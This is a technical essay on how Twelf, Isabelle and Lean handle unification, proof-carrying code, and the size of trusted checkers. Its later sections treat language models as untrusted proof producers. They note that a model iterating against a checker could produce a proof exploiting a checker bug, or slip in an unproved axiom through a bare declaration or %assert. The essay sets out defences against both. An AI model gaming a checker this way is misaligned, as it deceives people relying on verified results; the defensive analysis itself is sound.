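When an equation is outside the pattern class, Twelf postpones it as a constraint and continues with the others. Solving them may bring the postponed equation into the class. Suppose Twelf has postponed ?F a = g a a and then reaches ?F x = g x a, where x is bound. The second equation is a pattern, and its solution is ?F = λx. g x a. This makes the first equation g a a = g a a, which is true. Wang and Nadathur (2013), in *Towards Extracting Explicit Proofs from Totality Checking in Twelf*, state the general condition for problems with unknowns on only one side. Each unknown must occur at least once with only distinct bound variables as inputs, and that occurrence must not be inside an input of another unknown. The problem is then decidable and has a most general solution if it has any.

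Pfenning and Schuermann (1998), in *Twelf User’s Guide*, use the second rule for `forall` to show how an author can run into trouble. Suppose the rule had left T implicit, with the conclusion `proof (A T)` and no `{T:i}`. Using it to prove a statement q c c would then produce the equation

?A ?T = q c c

The quantified statement might be ∀x. q x c, ∀x. q c x or ∀x. q x x, each with ?T set to c. It might also be ∀x. q c c, with any value for ?T. If information elsewhere shows that the author started from ∀x. q x c, the equation becomes q ?T c = q c c, so ?T must be c. If nothing determines ?A, the constraint remains unsolved. The usual rule avoids this because the author has to supply T.

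According to Pientka, implementations store such constraints, return to them periodically, and try them a last time when reconstruction is complete. If any remain, Twelf rejects the declaration with the error "Typing ambiguous -- unresolved constraints". Reconstruction always terminates. It either succeeds with the most general result, fails with the mismatch it found, or ends undecided with the ambiguity error, which can happen to a valid proof. The proof's author can then add types or write out omitted inputs until reconstruction either succeeds or finds a mismatch. This always works because a term with nothing omitted needs only type checking, which is decidable.

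Twelf is less strict about queries. It can run a set of declarations as a logic program, in the style of Prolog, by searching for a term of a requested type. If it finds an answer while some equations are still unsolved, it prints the answer with a note saying so, but doesn't list the equations. The answer is correct only if those equations have a solution, so it can't yet count as a proof.

### Rechecking the finished term

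As with Lean's elaborator, nobody has to trust Twelf's reconstruction to accept a proof, because a separate program can recheck the finished LF term without unification. Pientka estimates that such a program takes a few hundred lines of code. She also proved, on paper, that her reconstruction algorithm produces only well-typed terms and finds the most general values when pattern unification can determine them. From the second result, people writing proofs can learn when to expect reconstruction to succeed, which they can't learn by checking its output.

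If an author leaves inputs out of a theorem's statement and the unifier fills them in wrongly, rechecking will not catch the error, because the checker will verify a proof of the wrong theorem. Twelf prints the reconstructed form of each declaration so the author can compare it with what they meant.

### When the theorem is about all proofs

People mainly use Twelf to prove theorems about a whole logic or programming language. One example is type preservation, which states that if a program of type T evaluates to a value, the value has type T. The usual proof is by induction on the evaluation. LF functions can't express such a proof because they can't behave differently depending on the form of their input. Twelf instead represents the proof as a relation between inputs and outputs and checks that the relation is total, meaning that every input has an output.

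Joining two lists is a small example:

```
app_nil  : append nil K K.
app_cons : append (cons X L) K (cons X M) <- append L K M.
```

The arrow `<-` means "if". The second clause means that if joining L to K gives M, then putting X at the front of L and joining the result to K gives M with X at the front. Both clauses are well typed, but the relation would also be well typed without the first clause, or with no clauses at all. LF type checking therefore doesn't establish that the relation gives a joined list for every two lists.

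For the first extra check, mode checking, the author declares the first two positions as inputs and the third as an output, and Twelf verifies that each clause can compute the output from the inputs. Termination checking verifies that recursive calls work on smaller inputs (here `L` is part of `cons X L`). Coverage checking verifies that some clause applies to every possible input, since a list is either `nil` or built with `cons`. A related check on outputs verifies that each clause can handle any result its recursive calls might return. For relations that work under binders, the author also declares which new variables and assumptions can appear, and Twelf checks the clauses against that declaration.

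For type preservation, the relation takes an evaluation and a typing derivation (a proof that the original program has its type), and returns a typing derivation for the value. The clause for function calls first applies the theorem to the part of the evaluation that produces the function. The clause handles only the case where the resulting typing derivation ends with the rule for functions, so Twelf has to exclude the example's other typing rule. That rule's conclusion is about a call, `app E1 E2`, while the value here is a function, `lam E`. The two terms have different heads, so they don't unify and the other rule can't apply.

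In coverage checking, a failure to unify is part of the proof. If the unifier wrongly reports failure, Twelf could drop a real case and then accept a false theorem. Checking finished terms wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the missing case has no term to check. During reconstruction, the same mistake only causes Twelf to reject a good proof. Coverage checking also can't drop a case because of an equation that the unifier has only postponed. Restricting unification to patterns helps because, within that class, a correct solver reports failure only when no unifier exists.

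Coverage checking can also catch mistakes that unification hides. Pfenning and Schuermann deliberately swap two inputs in the clause for function calls. Reconstruction still succeeds, because unification makes the types agree by requiring the call's argument to be the same expression as the function's body with its input filled in. The resulting clause is well typed but applies only to calls that meet this requirement, so the coverage checker lists ordinary calls as a missing case.

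Twelf's coverage check rejects some correct relations. Schürmann and Pfenning's *A Coverage Checking Algorithm for LF* notes that coverage is undecidable in general when types can depend on terms. For example, a relation with no clauses covers every proof of A exactly when A has no proofs, so a complete coverage checker would have to decide provability. Their algorithm always terminates, and either succeeds or returns possible counterexamples. The Twelf guide gives an example of a false alarm in a relation that copies expressions. To copy a function, the relation introduces a variable x, a variable y and the assumption that x copies to y. Twelf reports that there is no rule for copying y, although y appears only in copies. Ruling out that case would require analyzing the whole program, which Twelf doesn't attempt, so the programmer has to rewrite the relation with a single variable that copies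 to itself.

A successful totality check doesn't leave a record that someone else could verify. Wang and Nadathur describe this as a drawback of totality checking, which had become by far the more popular way to prove theorems about LF declarations in Twelf. The alternative, which few people had used, is to write the proof in M2, a logic designed for such theorems. An M2 proof comes with a proof term that a simpler program can check independently. Wang and Nadathur gave a method for turning a successful totality check into an M2 proof, and proved it correct. The method covers only theorems that need no lemmas and no assumptions about new variables, which excludes much of what people use Twelf for. For other theorems, anyone who doubts the result has to run Twelf again and trust its mode, termination and coverage checkers, together with the unification they rely on.

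The guide for version 1.4, from 2002, documents one soundness fault in this part of the system. Authors can define one type as an abbreviation for another, but coverage checking doesn't handle such definitions correctly. Pfenning and Schuermann warn that this "can lead to unsoundness" and discourage using the feature. Twelf checks termination once, when the author asks for it, and clauses added afterwards may invalidate the result. The `%freeze` command prevents later additions to a type. The `%assert` command accepts a theorem without proof, but only after the user has switched Twelf to an unsafe mode.

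### Proof-carrying code

In the 1990s, LF became the basis for proof-carrying code, a way to run programs from untrusted sources. In the scheme Necula and Lee (1996) describe in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, an operating system kernel receives machine code together with a formal proof that the code obeys a safety policy published by the kernel. The kernel checks the proof and then runs the code at full speed. Safety doesn't depend on who wrote the code or whether they are honest.

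Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* expresses "this code is safe" as a verification condition, a logical formula that a program computes by working backwards through the machine code. A load instruction adds the requirement that the code be allowed to read the address. A branch adds one requirement for each outcome. For a loop, the producer of the code supplies an invariant, a statement that is true at the start of every pass. The formula then requires that the invariant hold when the loop first begins, that each pass preserve it, and that it imply the promised result when the loop ends.

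Necula's main example is a hand-optimised assembly routine that adds up the numbers in a list, meant to work inside a system written in ML. Its loop invariant states that one register holds a list of the right type and another holds an integer. The producer computes the verification condition, and the recipient computes it too so that the producer can't substitute an easier formula. The producer sends the proof as an LF term, and the recipient type-checks it.

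If someone alters the code or the proof in transit, the check usually fails, and when it succeeds, the valid proof shows that the altered code still obeys the safety policy. Necula also tested the method on packet filters, small programs that run inside the kernel and select which network messages an application receives. The filters, written by hand in assembly, ran ten times faster than equivalent ones in a standard system that interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs.

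Necula found the proofs with Elf, Twelf's predecessor, which searched for a term of the required type by unification and backtracking. The recipient didn't have to trust this search, but did have to trust the LF checker, the typing rules in the safety policy, and the program that computes verification conditions. A later system for Java built on the same approach had 36,000 lines of trusted code, according to Appel and colleagues. Ordinary systems for running Java at the time had 50,000 to 200,000.

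### A checker of 2,668 lines

Appel and colleagues set out to build the smallest useful checker for this purpose. They removed the verification-condition program from the trusted base and described the processor, a Sparc, in higher-order logic, defining how each instruction changes the registers and memory. An illegal instruction or a forbidden memory access has no next state. A program is safe if, wherever it is loaded in memory, it can never reach a state with no next state. The producer must prove this from the description of the processor, and must also prove any typing rules or lemmas the proof uses.

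| Part of the trusted base | Language | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of logic and arithmetic | LF | 295 |
| How the processor decodes and executes instructions | LF | 1,465 |
| Definition of safety | LF | 105 |
| Parser | C | 428 |
| Type checking and comparison of terms | C | 167 |
| Storage of terms, input and output, errors, main program | C | 208 |
| Total | | 2,668 |

The 167 lines of type checking and comparison perform checks that users would otherwise have to trust Twelf to do correctly. Independent checkers for Lean run to roughly 6,000 to 8,000 lines, according to a tentative estimate by van Doorn (2025), a mathematician who uses Lean. These checkers handle a richer logic, and the count includes code for displaying terms.

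Keeping unification out of the checker made proof size a problem, because a proof with every input written out can be exponentially longer than the version an author types. Necula's systems left some inputs out and had the checker reconstruct them with a simple algorithm. In a later version, where a missing part had several possible values, the proof also stored the number of the right one. Appel and colleagues considered even these methods too complex for a minimal checker. They sent the complete term but stored each repeated part only once and referred to it wherever it recurred. One test proof took 287,285 lines of explicit Twelf and became about 4.2 million linked nodes. The checker verified its types in 9.4 seconds on a 2003 computer, compared with 43.8 seconds for Twelf, but relied on Twelf to prepare the file.

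Appel and colleagues had originally relied on Twelf to fill in missing inputs in the safety specification too. Anyone can recheck a proof after Twelf fills it in, but the filled-in specification determines what the theorem means. The team could have trusted Twelf's reconstruction and unification code, which is about 5,000 lines, nearly twice the size of their whole trusted base. Or they could have had people read Twelf's output, which expanded the specification from 1,700 lines to 11,000. Instead they rewrote the specification by hand with nothing left implicit, and reorganised it so that it grew by only 124 lines. People writing proofs could still leave inputs out, because Twelf filled them in before the proof reached the checker.

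Even a checker this small could contain a serious bug. Appel and colleagues cite a count of one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in early web browsers that ran Java. At that rate their trusted base would contain about one, although they wrote it far more carefully and avoided library code. The C compiler could also introduce a fault, but they point out that the compiled checker has only about 3,900 machine instructions, few enough for a determined person to read.

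### Language models as the untrusted producer

Proof-carrying code works the same way whoever or whatever wrote the program, so a language model can be the producer. Necula expected finding loop invariants and proofs to be the hard part, and left it to the producer, who could use analysis that takes a lot of computation or get human help. Models such as Claude Code, which wrote the compiler proofs described earlier, can now do much of that work. If a model proposes a wrong invariant, the proof fails and the recipient loses only time.

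The assumption of a hostile producer is useful too, even if the model does not intend to deceive. Appel and colleagues worried that an attacker could study a copy of the checker, find a bug, and design a proof that exploits it. A model that revises its output until a checker accepts it would stop at such a proof just as it would at a valid one. In several years of using Twelf to check proofs, Appel and colleagues had found bugs that made it reject valid proofs but none that made it accept an invalid one, though they had never tested it the way an attacker would. Years of ordinary use are therefore weak evidence of how reliable a checker would be against millions of machine-generated attempts. Running a second, independently written checker helps, but both would read the same specification, which made up about two-thirds of the trusted base in Appel and colleagues' system.

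The recipient of an AI-written LF proof can write the declarations and the statement, and accept only definitions from the model. A definition gives a name a type and a term, and the checker tests the term against the type. A bare declaration has no term to test, so the model could use one to add `invalid` as an axiom. Accepting only definitions isn't enough for totality proofs, because the clauses of a relation are declarations and there is no finished proof term to test. For these, the recipient has to freeze the types of the original logic, run Twelf's checks on the model's clauses, and refuse files that use `%assert` or abbreviations for types.

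The proof also guarantees only what the policy specifies. Necula's policy for the list routine required the routine to read only valid memory and return an integer, so one that always returned zero would pass.

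## Isabelle: unification inside the trusted kernel

Like Twelf, Isabelle lets its users define a logic and then write proofs in it. Lawrence Paulson developed the first version at Cambridge in the mid-1980s. Most users now work in Isabelle/HOL, which adds higher-order logic and a large library. Unlike Twelf, Isabelle normally keeps only the theorem, and its kernel calls the unifier itself. If the unifier returned a wrong answer, there would usually be no finished proof term to check for the mistake.

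### A proof state is a theorem

In Isabelle a rule is not a function on proofs, as in LF, but a statement in a small built-in logic, the metalogic, whose main symbols are ⟹ ("implies") and ⋀ ("for all"). The rule that equality is transitive looks like this:

?r = ?s ⟹ ?s = ?t ⟹ ?r = ?t

If the first two equations hold, so does the third. The names with question marks are metavariables, which Isabelle calls schematic variables.

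An unfinished proof has the same form. Paulson, in *The Foundation of a Generic Theorem Prover*, a paper from 1989, represents each state of a proof as a theorem that the remaining subgoals imply the goal. Take the earlier example of proving a = c from a = b and b = c. Isabelle starts from a theorem that is trivially true:

a = c ⟹ a = c

The part before the arrow is the only subgoal. Resolution joins a rule to a subgoal by unifying the rule's conclusion with it. It then applies the unifier throughout and puts the rule's premises in the subgoal's place. Here it unifies ?r = ?t with a = c, which leaves

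a = ?s ⟹ ?s = c ⟹ a = c

A known fact is a rule with no premises. Resolving the first subgoal with a = b therefore removes that subgoal and sets ?s to b, in the other subgoal too:

b = c ⟹ a = c

Resolving with b = c removes the last subgoal and leaves the theorem a = c.

A badly written LCF tactic could return subgoals that weren't enough to prove the goal. In Isabelle the subgoals are always enough, because each proof state is a theorem that the subgoals imply the goal. This guarantee depends on the correctness of the resolution step that produced the state.

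Many subgoals have variables of their own. To prove ∀z. G z ∨ H z, an author first reduces it to ⋀z. G z ∨ H z, and then wants to use the rule ?A ⟹ ?A ∨ ?B. The rule doesn't fit as it stands, because the values of ?A and ?B have to depend on z. Isabelle first lifts the rule over z, which turns both unknowns into functions:

(⋀z. ?A z) ⟹ (⋀z. ?A z ∨ ?B z)

Unification then sets ?A to G and ?B to H, and the new subgoal is ⋀z. G z. Isabelle lifts rules over a subgoal's assumptions in a similar way. Lifting is one reason Isabelle needs higher-order unification even for proofs in first-order logic. The equations in this example are higher-order patterns, so each has a single best answer. Rules that already contain unknown functions, such as induction, can produce equations that are not patterns.

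### Resolution as a kernel operation

Isabelle follows the LCF design, so only a fixed set of functions can create a theorem. Paulson and Makarius (2018), in *Pure/thm.ML*, the kernel's main source file, include resolution among those functions. (Makarius is Makarius Wenzel, Isabelle's main developer.) The function that carries it out, `bicompose_aux`, works in four steps:

1. It takes the rule's conclusion and the chosen subgoal, and strips off the assumptions and variables that lifting gave to both.
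2. It adds any flex-flex pairs left over from earlier steps and passes all the equations to the unifier, `Unify.unifiers`.
3. For each unifier that comes back, it applies the substitution to the other subgoals, the rule's premises and the goal.
4. It builds a new theorem from the results.

The function never compares the rule's conclusion with the subgoal to see whether the substitution made them equal. A revision from April 2024, which Wenzel maintains under the name wenzelm, follows the same steps and doesn't make the comparison either.

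Suppose the goal is 0 = 1 and the rule is ?x = ?x. No value of ?x makes the two match, so a correct unifier reports failure. If a faulty one returned ?x := 0, the kernel would remove the subgoal and record 0 = 1 as a theorem.

Other kernel functions do make this kind of comparison. One of them, `eq_assumption`, proves a subgoal that is the same as one of its assumptions. It compares the two terms without calling the unifier, allowing for renamed bound variables and the eta rule, and raises an error if no assumption matches.

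The kernel could check resolution in a similar way by performing it with only the metalogic's basic rules. Suppose the rule is A ⟹ B and the proof state is B′ ⟹ C, where the unifier should make B and B′ equal. The kernel would apply the unifier to both theorems, assume A, and derive B from the rule. It would then use B to derive C from the proof state, and turn the assumption A back into a premise, giving A ⟹ C. The basic rule for ⟹ allows the step from B to C only if the unifier has made B and B′ the same, so a wrong unifier would make that step fail.

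Paulson showed in 1989 that resolution can be derived in this way, but coded it directly because running the basic rules each time would be "painfully slow". Each resolution would create a series of intermediate theorems, and a proof may use thousands of resolutions. A compromise would be to keep the direct code and compare the two sides at the end of each resolution. This would take extra time and have to allow for flex-flex pairs, which are equations the unifier has postponed and whose sides can still differ.

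Direct coding makes the trusted base larger. In *Isabelle's Metalogic*, Nipkow and Roßkopf (2021) put the abstract type of theorems at about 2,500 lines, excluding the code for terms, types and unification, and add that the kernel has no clear boundary. Some of the kernel's code exists only for speed. For example, when a unifier assigns nothing in the proof state, `bicompose_aux` applies the substitution only to the rule's premises. If the rule was lifted, `bicompose_aux` also skips the assumptions that lifting added.

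Mistakes in this code can go unnoticed for a long time. One entry in the change log corrects how the kernel applies the unifier's result to types, in a shortcut that was then 20 years old. The entry doesn't mention any false theorem. In a mailing-list thread from around 2013 that includes René Neumann, someone recalls "a few breakdowns" that year in old code for combining rules. The developers responded by giving the resolution function three on-off settings, for eight variants in total. Nipkow and Roßkopf also mention a soundness problem that came from running parts of the kernel in parallel.

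### How the engine searches

Isabelle first tries a fast algorithm for higher-order patterns, the class of equations that Twelf solves. For equations outside that class, which Twelf would postpone, Isabelle runs a version of Huet's procedure that Paulson (1992) wrote in *Pure/unify.ML* to take "big steps". Huet's procedure works out an unknown function one symbol at a time, while Paulson's version copies the whole rigid side of the equation into the unknown at once. At each place in the term, it chooses between projection and imitation, always trying projection first.

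The engine returns a lazy sequence of unifiers. It computes the first, and computes another only if some other part of Isabelle needs it. It can therefore handle an equation with infinitely many solutions, such as ?X (f a) = f (?X a), for which it returns the identity function first.

Laziness doesn't help when there is no solution to return. On ?X (f a) = f (?X b), Huet's procedure searches forever. Isabelle stops because its engine has a depth limit, 60 by default, which users can change. The limit also means that Isabelle would never reach the first equation's solution that applies f 1,000 times.

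During the search, the engine leaves flex-flex pairs unsolved, even one as simple as ?a = ?b. According to a comment in the code, an attempt to solve such pairs immediately "caused numerous problems with no compensating advantage". The engine makes the easy assignments at the end and returns the remaining pairs with the unifier. The kernel stores them in the theorem, where they act as extra premises. If ?F a = ?G b is left over, the theorem holds only for values of ?F and ?G that satisfy this equation, so postponing it can't make the theorem false. Constant functions can always solve the pairs later, since Isabelle's logic requires every type to have at least one element.

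The occurs check also misses some solutions. An occurrence of an unknown is rigid if the symbols above it are all constants or bound variables, so that no substitution for another unknown could remove it. Huet proved that an equation between ?F and a larger term has no solution if the larger term contains a rigid occurrence of ?F without inputs. For example, ?G = f ?G has no solution. Paulson's check rejects the equation if ?F occurs rigidly at all, with or without inputs. According to a comment, this sacrifices completeness to reduce the risk of an endless search.

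Here is a contrived but solvable equation that the check rejects, where a is an object and x is a bound variable standing for a function from objects to objects:

λx. ?F x = λx. x (?F (λy. a))

The solution is ?F := λx. x a, which makes the left side λx. x a. On the right, ?F (λy. a) becomes (λy. a) a, which is a, so the right side is also λx. x a. Isabelle nevertheless reports that there is no unifier, because ?F occurs on the right with only the bound variable x above it.

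### When the first unifier is the wrong one

An equation with several solutions is a more common source of trouble. Isabelle's rule for replacing equals by equals, `subst`, is

?s = ?t ⟹ ?P ?s ⟹ ?P ?t

Suppose an author wants to prove Q a a, where Q is some relation, and already has two facts: `eq`, which is b = a, and `h`, which is Q b a. The plan is to replace the first a in the goal with b and then use `h`. Combining the rule with `eq` gives ?P b ⟹ ?P a, so Isabelle has to solve

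?P a = Q a a

This has the same form as ?F a = g a a, and it also has four solutions. Because the engine tries projection first, it returns them in this order:

| Order | ?P | New subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | λx. Q x x | Q b b |
| 2 | λx. Q a x | Q a b |
| 3 | λx. Q x a | Q b a |
| 4 | λx. Q a a | Q a a |

The author needs the third. The first is also a correct step, but it gives Q b b, which `h` can prove only after a further replacement. The fourth leaves the goal unchanged.

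Whether the proof succeeds depends on how the author writes it. This version fails:

```
apply (rule subst [OF eq])
apply (rule h)
```

Each `apply` is a separate command, so Isabelle settles on the first unifier before it reads the second line, and then can't match Q b b with `h`. Putting both steps in one command works:

```
apply (rule subst [OF eq], rule h)
```

When `rule h` fails on the first subgoal, Isabelle asks the lazy sequence for another unifier, and the third one succeeds. The author can also give the value of P:

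```
apply (rule subst [where P = "λx. Q x a", OF eq])
apply (rule h)
```

This leaves no alternatives for unification. All three scripts contain the same argument, and the kernel would accept the theorem from any script that derived it.

Paulson's 1989 paper describes using the rule "from ∀x. F x, conclude F y" backwards, which requires unifying ?F ?y with the goal and has many solutions. Isabelle happened to choose the correct unifier first when Paulson ran the example, but the paper recommends working forwards from the assumption instead. Isabelle's `RS` operator, which joins two theorems directly, checks for a second result and raises the error "multiple unifiers" if it finds one.

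This problem came up in programs that generate Isabelle proofs well before it came up with language models. On an Isabelle mailing list, Joachim Breitner asked what would happen if several unifiers were possible until a later assumption settled the choice. Dmitriy Traytel replied that Breitner would probably need to supply the property P in the induction rule, "to avoid HO [higher-order] problems". Isabelle can now find some of these values automatically. Since the 2025 release, its Sledgehammer tool, which looks for proofs with automatic provers, can work out which values a proof used and add them to the facts in the script.

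A language model can use the same methods, either writing out the property for each induction and replacement or combining steps so that Isabelle backtracks. If the model does neither, Isabelle may reject a valid argument, and the model has to work out from the error that the failure came from a wrong match rather than a mathematical mistake. This takes time and computing power, but a wrong match can't produce a false theorem.

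### Machine-written proofs and the trusted unifier

An incorrect substitution is much more serious, because the kernel would build a theorem from it. In each resolution step, the unifier receives terms that the script's author chose. A model that makes thousands of attempts therefore tests the unifier on thousands of equations that no person chose.

Paulson's file dates from 1992, and people have run it on a great many proofs. That counts in its favour, with the same reservation about ordinary use as for Twelf. The developers change the unifier cautiously, which avoids new faults but doesn't remove any existing ones. They withdrew one set of changes to how it handles variables of different types, noting that it was "too risky" to amend modules from 25 years ago.

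Someone who receives an AI-written Isabelle proof also has to check for oracles, which are functions that create theorems without proving them. Isabelle's version of Lean's `sorry` uses an oracle. The kernel records which oracles a theorem depends on, even when it keeps no other record of the proof. A wrong unifier wouldn't appear in that record, because the kernel treats resolution as an ordinary inference.

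### Proof terms

In 1989 Paulson called Milner's decision not to store proofs "a vital space savings", but noted that some people had come to regard it as a mistake. Stefan Berghofer and Tobias Nipkow added proof terms to Isabelle in 2000. When users turn on full recording, the kernel builds a proof term alongside each theorem.

The proof term for a resolution step records the result in terms of the basic rules, with the unifier's values filled in. A checker can therefore test exactly what `bicompose_aux` accepts without checking. In the 0 = 1 example, the proof term would apply the theorem 0 = 1 ⟹ 0 = 1 to a proof of 0 = 0. The basic rule for ⟹ requires the premise and the proved statement to match, so even a checker that doesn't implement unification would reject the proof.

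Berghofer and Nipkow also wrote a checker, which passed proof terms back through Isabelle's kernel. This repeated the inferences by a different route but still relied on the kernel's code for the basic rules. Nipkow and Roßkopf set out to build a checker that didn't rely on that code.

### A verified checker

Nipkow and Roßkopf wrote the first complete formal definition of Isabelle's metalogic, using Isabelle/HOL. The definition takes about 300 lines, and their paper presents most of it so that readers can judge it. Paulson's 1989 description was on paper and predated type classes, which group types by the operations they support and make the metalogic considerably more complex.

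Nipkow and Roßkopf then wrote a checker as a set of functions in Isabelle/HOL. It takes a proof term and works out what the term proves, applying one rule at a time and testing each rule's conditions. It fully reduces terms by the beta and eta rules before comparing them. Finally, it compares the result with the statement that Isabelle accepted as proved. They proved that whenever the checker accepts a proof, the statement follows from the theory's axioms and the proof's assumptions by the rules in their definition.

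The development is about 10,000 lines long. Nearly half is a library about types and terms, and another 3,000 lines derive further rules, many of them about equality. The checker and its correctness proof add only about 500 lines. Isabelle translates the checker into ML, the language of the kernel, and runs it each time an author proves a new named theorem.

| Logic | Lines of Isabelle checked | Total running time |
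|---|---|---|
| First-order logic | 4,500 | 45 seconds |
| ZF set theory | 55,000 | 25 minutes |
| HOL | 10,000 | 26 minutes |

The ZF figure covers everything in ZF that came with Isabelle. The HOL figure covers about 12% of HOL's Main library, including sets, functions, orderings, lattices and groups. On an ordinary laptop processor, checking took about 90% of the running time.

HOL was much slower per line because it uses type classes heavily and ZF doesn't use them at all. The checker repeatedly tests whether types and terms are well formed, looking up each name in a plain list that grows with every new constant, type or class. Checking the whole Main library would take more than three and a half hours even at a constant speed, and the growing lists would make it take longer. The seL4 proof is 20 times as long as the part of HOL that Nipkow and Roßkopf checked. In 2021, the checker could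 confirm substantial mathematics in set theory, but it was far from handling a proof about a large program. Nipkow and Roßkopf planned to use faster data structures, save the results of earlier checks and store repeated terms only once.

Their checker removes Isabelle's unifier from the trusted base for the proofs it accepts, but users still have to trust other software. About 150 lines of unverified code pass Isabelle's data to the checker. Users have to trust the part that passes the statement and the axioms, but not the part that passes the proof term, because any valid proof of the claimed statement will do. They also have to trust the code that reads the author's text, since they can't easily inspect the internal statement it produces.

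Isabelle's ordinary kernel, including its unifier, checked the proof that the checker is correct. This is circular, but it still makes an undetected error much less likely. A false theorem would get through only if the checker had a fault and Isabelle had also wrongly accepted the proof that it had none. Nipkow and Roßkopf point out that one has to start by trusting some theorem prover, and suggest moving the proof to a different prover that others have verified.

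The checker also treats definitions as axioms. If a definition in an AI-written file makes the logic inconsistent, the checker could confirm a proof of 0 = 1, because 0 = 1 would follow from that definition. Isabelle has separate tests meant to reject circular definitions, and these tests remain part of the trusted base.

By April 2024 the kernel could record proofs in a second, newer format, according to the revision maintained by wenzelm. For each resolution step, this format records the unifier as an explicit list of values for the unknowns.

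## Lean: unification outside the trusted kernel

Lean's kernel, unlike Isabelle's, contains no unifier. It checks the finished proof term, so a mistake in unification could lead Lean to accept a false theorem only if something else also failed.

### Filling in a term

Here is a short proof that some natural number is greater than 3:

```
theorem big : ∃ n : Nat, n > 3 :=
  Exists.intro 4 (by decide)
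```

The lemma `Exists.intro` needs four inputs: a type, a property of objects of that type, one object, and a proof that the object has the property. The author supplies the object, 4, and leaves the proof to `decide`, a tactic that proves a statement by computing that it is true.

The elaborator creates metavariables ?α and ?p for the type and the property. The lemma's conclusion is `Exists ?p`, and the goal is notation for `Exists (λn. n > 3)`, where n is a natural number. The elaborator unifies the two with `isDefEq`, which sets ?α to Nat and ?p to λn. n > 3. The elaborator leaves `by decide` until last and puts a metavariable of type ?p 4 in its place. By the time the tactic runs, ?p has a value and ?p 4 computes to 4 > 3. If `decide` had run first, it would have had no definite statement to test.

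The elaborator then replaces every metavariable with its value. Apart from a few inputs inside the last part, the kernel receives this term:

Exists.intro Nat (λn. n > 3) 4 (of_decide_eq_true (Eq.refl true))

### One answer, without alternatives

`isDefEq` either makes two expressions equal, assigning metavariables as it goes, or fails. When the outermost symbols agree, it compares their arguments pair by pair. It solves higher-order patterns by inversion, as Twelf does. When the two sides look different, it can unfold definitions and try again. It can also postpone an equation until more metavariables have been assigned.

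Outside the pattern class, Lean often takes a shortcut. On ?F a = g a a, where a is a constant, Twelf waits and Isabelle lists four solutions. Lean matches the two sides from the right. The last inputs are both a, so Lean sets ?F to g a (the same function as λx. g a x, by eta). It doesn't keep the other three solutions, so if a later step needs λx. g x a, the proof fails and the author has to supply ?F. Lean takes the shortcut because it is so often right. For example, a programmer whose code leads to ?M ?A = List Nat almost always means ?M to be List and ?A to be Nat, although ?M could be a function that ignores its input.

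Rocq divides the work in the same way. Its unifier fills in the unknowns, and its kernel rechecks the finished term with a separate comparison procedure. But the two kernels don't accept the same terms. Both systems arrange types in a hierarchy of universes, because a type of all types would bring back a version of Russell's paradox. In Lean, `Nat` belongs to `Type`, which belongs to `Type 1`, and so on. Rocq counts a type in one universe as a member of every higher one, but Lean doesn't, so Lean rejects the claim `Nat : Type 1` while Rocq accepts its counterpart. Where a member of `Type 1` is required, a Lean author has to use a copy of `Nat` in that universe.

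### Four premises

*Formal verification of the S-two AIR*, which verifies part of a cryptographic proof system in Lean, gives the usual reason for not trusting a proof assistant's automation. If faulty automation produces an invalid proof, *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) argues, the kernel will reject it. For the unifier, that argument has four premises:

1. The kernel receives a complete term, with no unknowns left in it.
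2. The kernel rechecks every step of the term without the unifier.
3. The kernel is correct, meaning that its logic is consistent and its code follows that logic.
4. The statement in the finished term is the one the author intended.

If all four premises hold, no mistake in `isDefEq` can make Lean accept a false theorem. The premise that the kernel is correct failed more than once in 2026. In July, Lean (2026) fixed a fault that could have let the kernel accept a proof of any statement. The kernel can't test the last premise, because the elaborator also fills in gaps in the theorem statement and the kernel has no record of what the author meant.

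### Whether the term is complete

The elaborator and the kernel use the same format for expressions. It includes metavariables, but the kernel rejects them, as Carneiro explains in *Lean4Lean*, which describes a second Lean checker. The kernel also rejects free variables, which are variables that no surrounding λ or "for all" introduces. A proof with a free variable could depend on an assumption that the theorem doesn't state.

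In July 2026 this ban turned out to have a gap. The kernel wasn't checking for free variables in the values of opaque declarations, which are definitions it never unfolds. Lean's release notes list the added check among the kernel's soundness fixes. According to the notes on version 4.32.1 (2026), Patrick Hulin found the gap with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Exploiting it takes a malicious metaprogram, a program that runs inside Lean while Lean processes a file. Such a program could already get a bad proof accepted in more direct ways.

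One of those ways is to add a theorem to Lean's list of accepted results without sending the kernel any term to check. The tool lean4checker catches this by sending everything in a compiled file through the kernel again. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, someone who accepts a proof without exporting it has to trust Lean's elaborator and parser as well as its kernel. The first premise is therefore safest for an AI-written proof when a separate program checks an exported copy. Lean recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that may be dishonest, and Hulin's fault didn't affect it.

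### Whether the kernel rechecks every step

In the proof of `chain`, the unifier had to set ?y to b. Suppose a fault made it choose c. The kernel would receive

@Eq.trans Nat a c c h1 h2

With these inputs, the lemma requires a proof of a = c and then a proof of c = c. When a term applies a function to an input, the kernel works out the input's type and compares it with the function's parameter type. Here h1 proves a = b, so the kernel compares a = b with a = c, finds two different variables in the same position, and rejects the term. If a faulty unifier picked an unintended value that still made all the types agree, the result would be another valid proof of the same statement.

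The kernel catches mistakes of this kind in practice. Lean's release notes describe a fault in `grind`, an automatic tactic, that could treat two forms of the same constant as different values. In one case `grind` built a proof that the kernel rejected. In *Getting `(kernel) application type mismatch` in theorems* (June 2025), a user called aron described two theorems about an occurs check that the elaborator accepted but the kernel rejected with a type mismatch, and asked whether this was a bug in Lean.

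The kernel also has a shortcut that could undermine the second premise. To save time, it can work out a term's type without checking the term, assuming it has already checked it. A checker that used this shortcut too early would let an invalid step through. The Lean Kernel Arena, a site that runs Lean checkers on a shared set of tests, includes a test for this mistake. The test defines a structure that holds a proof of False, builds one from a proof of True, and then extracts the contents as a proof of False. A checker with this flaw accepts the result because it reads the type of the contents from the structure's definition without checking that the proof put in has that type.

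Sonanoda, an experimental checker, rejects that term. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, it also rechecked a 100-million-line export of all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in 6.3 minutes. Sonanoda has no elaborator, so it accepted all of those proofs without using Lean's unifier.

### What the kernel still has to decide

With no metavariables left, the kernel has no values to find, but it still has to check whether pairs of complete terms are equal. In `big`, the proof of 4 > 3 ends in `Eq.refl true`, which proves true = true, but the lemma around it requires a proof of decide (4 > 3) = true. The kernel has to compute decide (4 > 3) and check that the result is true. The same short proof would work for a statement that takes a billion steps to compute, so the length of a proof is a poor guide to how long it takes to check.

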